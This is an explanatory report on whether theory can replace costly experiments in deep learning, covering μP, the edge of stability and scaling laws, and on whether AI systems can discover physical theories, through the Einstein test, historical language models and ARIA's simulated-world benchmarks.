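Even a complete proof would not let an engineer calculate the drag on a wing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while real fluids are made of molecules, so singularities have no immediate practical consequences. Understanding why they form might still help. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence, but other mathematicians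 said that OpenAI's 166-page proof was very hard to read and had taught them little so far.

### Can a problem be too hard for any insight?

Better ideas made it possible to calculate black-hole mergers and the proton's mass. For some other problems, there are good reasons to think that no idea will provide a fast method that always works. One example comes from spin glasses, which are materials whose atoms act as small magnets that interact in conflicting ways. In a simple model, each atom i points up (sᵢ = 1) or down (sᵢ = −1), and the energy is

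E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. A pair with positive J has less energy when its atoms point the same way, and a pair with negative J has less when they point opposite ways. If three atoms form a triangle and every J is −1, no arrangement can satisfy all three pairs. With 300 atoms there are 2³⁰⁰ arrangements to consider.

In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest energy of such a model on a three-dimensional grid is "NP-hard". This means that a method that solved every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of atoms would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as many kinds of scheduling. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this.

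A related assumption may already have been disproved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long some of these problems take. Even if the disproof is right, it does not by itself provide a fast method for spin glasses.

Barahona's theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical case is hard. For example, if every J is positive, the problem is easy, because the energy is lowest when all the atoms point the same way. The theorem also doesn't rule out good approximations. And physicists don't always need the lowest energy to predict what a material will do, since a real spin glass usually gets stuck in a higher-energy state as it cools.

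Training a neural network can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest similarly proved that, for a network of only three units with two possible outputs each, it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples perfectly. Yet researchers routinely train networks with billions of weights to fit their data well. The theorem also concerns only whether such weights exist, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to predict which weights a particular training run will produce.

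### The edge of stability

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the network's design, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and can record every weight at every step. They argue that complexity makes the result hard to predict, because many weights interact and the data has no simple description.

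Researchers can therefore overlook a simple pattern for years even though it follows from rules they wrote themselves. Consider a loss with one weight x,

L = ½kx²,

where k is the curvature. The gradient is kx, so a step of gradient descent changes x to x − ηkx = (1 − ηk)x. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηk lies between −1 and 1, which requires k to be less than 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20.

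| Curvature k | x is multiplied at each step by | x after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 117 |

In a real network, the curvature differs between directions and changes as the weights move. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. Standard theory assumed a step size η small enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

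In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness while training several kinds of network, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness typically rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above. The loss rose and fell from step to step, as the table would suggest, but it kept falling over longer periods. The researchers called this the edge of stability. Most practical training uses a small random batch of data at each step, and the sharpness then tends to settle below 2/η.

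Theorists later explained why the weights don't fly apart. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, moderate oscillations push a² − b² towards zero. Where this network fits its training example, the sharpness is

a² + b² = √((a² − b²)² + 4),

so it falls too, until training is stable again. In larger networks, ordinary progress in training tends to raise the sharpness while oscillations lower it, and the two effects balance near 2/η.

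Gradient descent dates from 1847, and mathematicians had known the limit of 2/η for decades. A theorist could in principle have worked out the edge of stability from the update rule, but experimenters noticed it first. Cohen and another group of colleagues have since derived equations that closely follow the average path of the weights. Solving these equations requires knowing the curvature all along the path, which takes more computation than the training run they describe.

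### When the calculation is the experiment

Calculation and measurement require different resources, so physicists can choose whichever is easier. Measuring the proton's mass is much easier than calculating it, and far more precise. Simulating two merging black holes requires a computer but no access to real black holes, and in 2005 it was the only way to learn what a merger looks like.

Machine-learning researchers don't have this choice. To calculate exactly where gradient descent will end, they have to work out the gradient, move the weights and repeat this for every step, which is all that a training run does. For language models, a common estimate of the work is

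6ND operations,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A small model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about three and a half days. Someone who wanted to calculate the result instead of running the experiment would need the same chip for the same three and a half days.

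A cleverer method might find the same weights with less work. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but such a method would itself be a more efficient way to train networks. FlashAttention, a program released in 2022, is a modest example. It computes the same attention layers as earlier programs, apart from rounding, but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory, which made experiments faster without making any of them unnecessary.

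Calculation and experiment are the same thing only for the training itself. Some other questions depend on facts about the world that cannot be calculated from the weights, such as how users will respond to a finished model and whether the training data resembles the data the model will receive in use.

To save compute, researchers need shortcuts that predict what they want to know without following every step. In the one-weight example, the weight after t steps is exactly (1 − ηk)ᵗ times its starting value, and a computer can raise a number to the millionth power with about 25 multiplications. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the networks in use today, because their curvature keeps changing.

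A shortcut can also work by predicting less. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can calculate their paths, but the pressure follows from the temperature and the density. Researchers seldom care about a network's individual weights either. If they train the same network twice from different random starting weights, the final weights differ a great deal, while the loss is usually almost the same. This suggests that the loss depends on far fewer things than the weights do, so researchers may be able to predict it from much smaller runs. By the formula above, a run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data needs only a hundredth of the computation.

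### Simulating a network by thinking

One reply is that enough thinking could replace even the arithmetic. Tom Davidson discusses this idea in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in response to sceptics who say that nobody can know what works in machine learning without running the experiments. In a toy example that he tentatively credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AI systems could find out the result of any experiment without running it, by doing the network's calculations in their heads.

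Davidson says this will not be feasible in practice. He is arguing against an economic formula in which a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of progress, however much thinking researchers add. The example shows that the formula cannot be right for an infinite amount of thinking, but it does not show whether the formula is roughly right for any amount people could actually have.

A rough estimate shows that the idea is far from practical. If eight billion people each did one operation every ten seconds without sleeping, they would need about 4,800 years to reproduce the small training run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An AI system would need far more compute to work through the run than the run itself used. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. If it needs ten tokens to work out one operation, the whole simulation takes 2.4 × 10³² operations.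 A chip that could finish the training run in three and a half days would need about 19 billion years to simulate it this way.

A more efficient AI system would reduce this figure, but its thinking would still run on chips. Unless it found a shortcut, simulating a training run would take at least as many operations as the run itself. Even purely mathematical thinking uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

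Davidson's more practical suggestions rely on experiments rather than simulations of whole runs. He expects large numbers of capable AI researchers to use smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. These methods could save a great deal of compute, but the amount saved depends on how well small or unfinished runs predict the results of large ones.

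## Has theory run ahead of experiment in machine learning?

In a few cases machine-learning practitioners have learned something useful from a derivation before they found it by trial and error. The clearest case is a rule from 2020 for carrying the best training settings from a small network to a much larger one. In 2022 researchers used it to tune a language model with 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on one with 40 million. The rule seems to work partly for a different reason than its inventors gave, however. Theorists have had less success with scaling laws, which researchers found by fitting curves to the results of training runs.

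### Why the best step size depends on width

The best step size usually changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that widening an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units shifted the best step size by about a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly with the narrow network's best step size.

The reason is that large sums grow faster when their terms are correlated. If n numbers of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is about √n in size. If they all have the same sign, the total is n in size. For n = 10,000, that is about 100 compared with 10,000. A network's starting weights are random, so the terms in its sums mostly cancel at first. But updates are correlated because they come from the data, as Microsoft's *µTransfer* explains, so their effects add up much faster.

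Consider a network with n hidden units and no other complications,

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

Practitioners usually start with weights u of size about 1 and v of size about 1/√n, which makes the output about 1 when x = 1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes each v by θu and each u by θv, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. The output becomes

Σvu + θΣu² + θΣv² + θ²Σuv.

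Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and their sum Σu² is about n. A step size that works for a narrow network is therefore far too large for a wide one.

### Frozen and changing features

The obvious fix is to divide the step size by n. The output then changes by a reasonable amount, because the effects of n tiny changes in the weights v add up in the same direction. But the values of the hidden units, ux, hardly change. Each changes by about 1/n^(3/2), or one part in a million when n is 10,000.

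In the limit of infinite width, a network's internal features do not change during training, so it learns only by recombining the random features it started with. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime. The mathematics is much easier in this regime, but Simon and colleagues note that theorists who rely on it often overestimate how much data real networks need.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Greg Yang and Edward Hu found a scaling that lets the features change, which they called the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. For the network above, μP starts v at size 1/n instead of 1/√n, divides the step size for v by n and multiplies the step size for u by n.

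| Scaling | Change in the output after one step | Change in each hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, step size 1 | about n | about 1/√n |
| Usual, step size 1/n | about 1 | about 1/n^(3/2) |
| μP | about 1 | about 1 |

Yang and Hu also proved that, within a broad class of scalings, any in which training is stable and the network learns must either freeze the features or let them change, with no intermediate case. Like symmetry arguments in physics, their argument uses a few general requirements to eliminate most of the candidates. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to training rules such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and is widely used for language models.

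### Tuning a small model to train a large one

As μP networks get wider, their training approaches a common limit. This suggested that the best settings should converge too, so researchers could find them on a narrow network and copy them to a wide one. Yang, Hu and their colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested the idea in *Tensor Programs V*.

Researchers tuned the settings on a version of the language model GPT-3 that was 256 units wide, with about 40 million weights, then copied them to a version 4,096 units wide, with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once, whereas a direct search would have required training the large model with every combination of settings tested. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size overall and was comparable to one twice as large.

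This comparison had flaws. The researchers retrained GPT-3 with its original settings as a control but mistakenly gave it an older type of attention layer. They also had to train the new model with more precise arithmetic because its training kept failing. The new model's loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the control, but some of that difference may not be due to μP.

A test on BERT, an earlier language model, gave a clearer result. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million weights, using about as much compute as training the 350-million-weight version once. With settings copied from the small model, the large one reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings without μP, training failed.

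Companies soon adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several models whose published recipes use versions of it, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 paper.

μP tells researchers how the best step size changes with width, but they still have to find its value by experiment. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data do not transfer reliably. Yang and his colleagues also could not explain why the method saves so much compute. The small network must be wide enough to have the same best settings as the large one, yet narrow enough to perform much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. They left this as a "theoretical puzzle".

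### Extensions and a faulty assumption

Researchers have since extended μP beyond width. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a version for depth, which divides the contribution of each block of layers by the square root of the number of layers. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives one for networks that learn to solve the equations of physics. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) uses μP to save compute in particle physics, where networks can replace slow calculations of collisions. *σTransfer* (October 2026) extends the approach to estimates of how uncertain a network's predictions are.

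More than three years after the GPT-3 experiment, Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate transfers under μP but shifts significantly under the usual scaling. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), this was the first formal proof, and it covers only linear networks.

Kosson and colleagues found a more serious gap between theory and practice. They start from the relation

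relative change in a layer's output = alignment ratio × relative change in its weights.

The alignment ratio measures how much better a layer's updates line up with its inputs than its weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows as the square root of the network's width, so it makes relative weight changes smaller in wider networks. In measurements on language models, this assumption held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width, which left μP's updates too small for wide networks.

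One cause is the large number of examples in each update. In the simplest version of the theory, an update comes from a single example and lines up perfectly with it. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, each update averaged over about a million tokens. If the examples are unrelated, each of the others affects a given example's output about 1/√C as much as the example itself does, where C is the width. These effects have random signs, so B of them add up to about √B times the size of one. Together, the other examples therefore have about √(B/C) times the effect of the example itself, or about 23 times for a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048.

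Weight decay corrects the problem. Once its shrinking of the weights balances the growth from updates, the relative weight changes are proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. When a network becomes m times as wide, μP divides η by m, so the relative changes shrink by a factor of √m unless researchers also multiply λ by m, which keeps the changes the same at every width. Several groups had already found by experiment that μP works well only when λ is increased in this way.

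For most of a long training run, practitioners get good results by overriding the updates that μP prescribes. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly helps by keeping the first updates small. They sometimes got the same benefit by raising the step size more gradually at the start of training, although this could need extra tuning. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) offers another simple substitute for μP. Changing one part of the usual scaling makes settings transfer about as well.

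These findings weaken the explanation more than the method. Dirac likewise predicted the positron by assuming a sea of unobservable electrons, an idea physicists later gave up. Both predictions came before the tests and were useful, but the successful tests did not show that every step of the arguments was right.

### Starting weights for very deep networks

In a deep network, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by some factor. A factor of 1.1 makes the signal about 14,000 times larger after 100 layers, and a factor of 0.9 makes it almost vanish. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived a rule for the size of the starting weights that keeps this factor close to 1, but they assumed that the units are roughly linear.

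Because ReLU units discard negative totals, they halve the average squared signal at every layer. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that doubling the variance of the starting weights would compensate. Without this correction, the squared signal would shrink by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, over 30 layers. In the same paper, they trained a 30-layer network that failed to learn with the older rule, which lacked the correction. Practitioners still widely use He's rule.

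Theorists at Stanford and Google then used methods from statistical physics to study how differences between inputs change as they pass through layers with random weights. Depending on the starting weights, either all inputs end up looking alike or tiny differences grow chaotically. In 2016 they predicted that extremely deep networks should be trainable only near the boundary between these two cases. Lechao Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in 2018 by training a plain network with 10,000 layers. By then, practitioners had found another way to train very deep networks. They added each block's input to its output, a design called a residual connection, and trained networks with over 1,000 layers.

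### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, came from non-equilibrium physics, the study of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed destroying an image by adding a little noise at a time and training a network to reverse the process. In a common version, each step changes the image x to

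√(1 − β) x + √β ε,

where ε is random noise and β is a small number. With β = 0.01, less than 1% of each original pixel value remains after 1,000 steps. The network can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new image one step at a time.

The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the forward steps are small enough, the reverse steps have the same simple mathematical form, so the network only has to learn a few numbers for each pixel at each step. They confirmed in the same paper that the method could generate small images.

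The method attracted little attention until 2020, when Jonathan Ho and colleagues used it to produce images competitive with those from the leading methods. They used a different network and a simplified loss. The loss departed from the weighting in the original derivation, but they kept it because it gave better images. The good idea had come from physics five years earlier, but nobody could calculate how good the images would be.

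### Exponents that nobody can yet predict

Researchers found scaling laws by measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, provided there is enough data and training. Using ten times as many weights then reduces the loss by about 16%. They obtained the exponent by fitting it to the results of many training runs.

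Theorists have proposed several explanations for the exponent. In one, by Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data varies. An exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53. But the theory predicts the exponent only if researchers can measure d separately. Other theories trace the exponent to different properties of the data, and it may also depend on the network's design and the training rule.

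In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could robustly predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance across realistic settings. They pointed to some recent progress, including an attempt by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues in February to derive scaling laws from the statistics of natural language. The history of physics is somewhat encouraging, since Kepler fitted his laws of planetary motion to observations nearly seventy years before Newton published an explanation for them.

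### Learning mechanics

Simon and his thirteen co-authors expect theory to catch up with experiment. They propose a research programme called learning mechanics, based on a comparison with the physics of motion. During training, a network's weights move through the space of possible weights much as a body moves through ordinary space. Gradients act as forces, and the loss resembles potential energy. They aim to predict overall quantities such as the loss, not the path of every weight, and give five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible.

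| Evidence | Example in machine learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases can be solved exactly | networks with only linear layers | the hydrogen atom |
| Very large systems become simpler | infinite width | a gas with infinitely many particles |
| Overall quantities follow simple laws | scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
| Theory can separate the effects of different settings | μP | the Reynolds number in fluids |
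| Different systems behave alike | similar features in different networks | different materials near a phase transition |

A network with two weights shows what an exact solution can reveal. Suppose f(x) = abx has to learn a pattern of strength s, so that ab should equal s. If a and b start equal, their product p changes under gradient flow at the rate

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Starting from a tiny value, the network learns a pattern four times as strong in roughly a quarter of the time. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deeper linear networks also learn the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

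Some of the evidence for the last row comes from diffusion models, which can produce almost identical images from the same starting noise even when their designs are very different. Researchers have also found that large networks represent information in increasingly similar ways as they improve. This finding is less certain because the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that modern networks have revealed many new regularities to explain, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated. They reply that theories of individual parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, and cite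 μP, scaling laws and some newer training rules. Scaling laws are a weak example because they came from fitting curves to data. A third objection is that AI will solve the problem first. They reply that people will probably stay involved, and that a theory people can understand would help them oversee AI systems.

They do not expect thinking to replace experiments. Their first advice to newcomers is "Do experiments frequently", and they recommend including some in every paper. Experiments can check assumptions, show where a theory fails and reveal new phenomena to explain. They describe experiments as cheap and quick, which is true for the small networks that theorists usually study but not for the largest training runs.

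### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still argue that theory has mostly explained or tuned methods that others found by trial and error. Nobody derived the transformer from theory, for instance. μP helps practitioners choose settings for transformers, and He's rule did the same for ReLU networks, but both designs came before the theory. Simon and colleagues themselves write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

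A method can also be useful when the explanation for it is wrong. The inventors of batch normalisation thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Practitioners had used it successfully for three years when, in 2018, other researchers added noise that made the distributions unstable again and found that the method still helped.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows how theory can contribute after the fact. It treats the influence of one training example on another as a force, and uses this to explain odd behaviour in existing methods for adjusting trained language models. The explanations then suggested improvements. A sceptic would say that this is valuable, but that the methods and their problems existed before the theory.

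The sceptics are largely right that designs have come from experiment rather than theory, but there are exceptions. Yang and Hu derived μP's scaling before anyone used it to tune a large model, and diffusion models began as a theoretical proposal. A correct prediction of the scaling exponent for a new kind of data, published before anyone trained networks on it, would be stronger evidence against the sceptics. So would a design or training rule, worked out on paper, that beat well-tuned alternatives at large scale without a long search for the right details. Theorists could also predict where their own methods will fail. They could have done this for μP, whose assumptions break down, but researchers found that good results required a different weight decay before anyone explained why.

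## Can AI systems reach physical theories from limited data?

No AI system has yet worked out a major physical theory using only the evidence that its human discoverers had. This is weak evidence about what today's best models can do, because they were all trained on text about relativity and so cannot be tested fairly. Researchers have trained some models only on old books and newspapers, which makes a fair test possible, but these models struggle even with school science. Researchers have therefore also tested AI systems on invented laws hidden in simulated worlds and on unsolved problems in present-day physics.

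### The Einstein test

The Einstein test measures whether an AI system can repeat a famous discovery given only what people knew beforehand. Researchers proposed it in 2025 and published a fuller procedure in May 2026. A committee of experts chooses the discovery, and the system learns only from text written before it, which for special relativity means before 1905. The testers then describe a problem that puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts will turn out to matter. The system passes if its answer is mathematically equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

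The system may also request experiments, and the testers supply any result that people could have obtained at the time. Passing the test would therefore not show that a system can do without experiments, unless the testers also counted its requests.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity (quoted in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). He would count success as a sign that AI had matched the full range of human abilities. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he thinks current systems cannot produce hypotheses of this kind.

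A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and his first calculation of how much gravity bends starlight, so a complete collection of writing would include both. The system would still have to find curved space-time and the right equations, which took Einstein another four years. With a 1906 cutoff, it would have to find the equivalence principle as well.

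Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models cannot make that earlier step. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument. Models learn by reducing errors, but Newton's theory left almost none to reduce, and astronomers had blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet. Zahavy expects a system trained to reduce errors would have done the same. He believes Einstein succeeded by imagining what a falling person feels, and that language models have no body to help them imagine this.

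However, researchers can train a system to look for contradictions as well as errors in the data. Einstein started from a contradiction between Newton's theory and special relativity. Zahavy also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The most important of those assumptions was in print by 1911, so if he is right, a model might pass Hassabis's test without making the step that Zahavy considers essential.

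### Models trained only on old text

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is an early attempt at such a test. It has 3.29 billion parameters, and Hla trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on additional physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the last stage of training for one version, which used reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The model is given evidence that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to work out why the old physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

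Even a perfect score would not mean passing the Einstein test. The prompts concentrate on the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay, which we now know were the results that mattered. A physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. Explaining why a theory fails is also easier than finding its replacement. Anyone who designs the scoring today knows modern physics, so the scores can steer the model towards it.

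Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Two other teams have built larger models with later cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with other historical models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most of these questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

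| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% | 36% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. A modern model with four billion parameters answers 77% of the easier questions and 52% of the harder ones. Part of the gap comes from questions about things nobody knew at the time. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared their model with an otherwise identical one trained on web pages. Removing such questions roughly halved the difference between the two. But GPT-1900 still has trouble with school science, so it was never likely to discover relativity, and its failure to do so is no evidence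 that a stronger model would fail.

Levine and his colleagues also tested whether their models trained on text from before 1931 could learn something entirely new to them, the programming language Python. They showed the models a few programs and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models did better. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

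### Leaks from the future

A historical model is useful for this purpose only if its training text contains nothing from after the cutoff. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from the training text of TypewriterLM, then tested the model on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event.

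Levine and colleagues got a similar result for talkie with nearly 5,000 events. Yet an earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one has also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An average over thousands of events can therefore look right even when particular facts have leaked.

A very small leak could spoil an Einstein test. By Yudkowsky's count, 27 bits can be enough to pick out a theory. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so the phrase "gravity curves space and time" carries about that much. The phrase would save a theorist years of looking in the wrong place, even though it doesn't contain Einstein's equations.

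Later training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and one version of talkie started writing numbered lists like those on today's websites. A modern judge could introduce modern physics in the same way.

### Could a leading model take the test?

Someone would have to train a new model for the purpose, and there may not be enough old text. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations by the 6ND formula, at least 500 times fewer than leading models use. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less text than a 1931 cutoff.

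Text quality is another problem. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary computer transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The larger historical models were also trained mostly on English text, whereas Einstein published his early work on gravity in German.

Better transcription and more languages would help. Researchers could also train a historical model to reason using computer-generated mathematics problems, which need not reveal any later physics. Until someone tries this at a much larger scale, nobody can say whether a system as capable as today's best would have found general relativity.

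### Finding laws in invented worlds

Another way to test a leading model is to use laws that are new to everyone. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five simulated worlds with about five invented rules each. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, the system of AI agents it tested. One agent makes initial observations, another proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment with three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until the agents submit a theory.

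The results, which ARIA published in June 2026, varied widely.

| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 in each | at most 3 in each |

These results are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat laws they have read about, because ARIA kept the rules secret and designed them to differ from those on Earth. But the ecology, genetics and physics worlds had some rules that no model discovered. Both models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may do better.

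The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A system that finds every rule in half of its runs would have an 87.5% chance of getting full marks (1 − (½)³). ARIA also deducted nothing for wrong rules. An agent could get full marks by submitting five correct rules and fifteen false ones, but a scientist given that list would have to test all twenty.

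Albert's agents could also experiment freely until time ran out, so their success shows only that AI can find laws by experiment. A second benchmark, ARIA, charged agents for each experiment. The agents had to find the best mixture of 40 simulated materials, and letting them write their own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little.

### Working out what known theories imply

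Physicists have had more success with AI when the theory already exists and the hard part is calculating with it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a result about gluons, the carriers of the strong force. A gluon spins in one of two ways relative to its direction of motion. According to a standard argument, a collision in which one gluon spins differently from all the others has an amplitude of zero in the simplest approximation. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists had got stuck trying to prove a conjecture about such amplitudes.

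GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and a more powerful internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the proof and checking the calculations by hand. In February 2026 they published a preprint showing that these amplitudes are not always zero. Two of its five authors worked for OpenAI, but anyone with the right training can check the mathematics. Strominger could not say whether his group would have found the answer the next day or never.

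The result follows from the accepted equations, so no experiment was necessary. The achievement is therefore more like Oppenheimer's proof that Dirac's holes could not be protons than like Dirac's equation. The physicists also chose the problem and stated it precisely.

GPT-6 Astra played a similar part when the physicist Nathaniel Craig, then visiting OpenAI, worked on the weak force. Physicists can calculate the strong force on a grid of points, but this is much harder for the weak force because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. According to Craig's account, quoted in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he proposed extending a method from 1998, and Astra led the proof after several rounds of revision with him and outside experts.

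Current models do very well on physics problems with definite answers. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 physics errors. The rest came from flawed questions or bad marking. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is not yet clear whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. The physicist Suvrat Raju told Sky News Arabia that models still lack the taste to choose a question worth studying.

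### Has AI produced a new framework?

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions and predictions, new equations and laws, and new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus or general relativity. They give examples of AI making discoveries in the first two categories, including predictions of how proteins fold and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but none in the third.

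Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work, not to a lack of originality, since a computer can generate any number of new ideas. The best physicists make this judgment partly by instinct and rarely write down how, so models have few examples to learn from. Shalyt and colleagues add that models learn to agree with the consensus, whereas a new framework usually looks wrong to specialists at first.

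This is plausible, but the fact that AI has not produced a new framework is weak evidence for it, because human physicists rarely produce them either. If all the world's physicists together produce one every ten years on average, an AI system as productive as all of them combined would still have about an 82% chance of producing none in its first two years. Shalyt and colleagues accept that the difficulty may lie partly in physics itself, if the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test.

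A system could also match some of the predictions in this report without reaching the third category. Shalyt and colleagues place the Higgs mechanism in the second category because Higgs and the others worked within an existing framework.

The most ambitious claim so far is a quantum theory of gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford, developed with GPT-6 Astra over several months and published as a preprint in November 2026. In Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he says that in such work the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and check arguments. Chandrasekaran reports a finite answer for a process involving two gravitons where the usual approximation gives infinity, and he recovers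 Einstein's equations at large scales.

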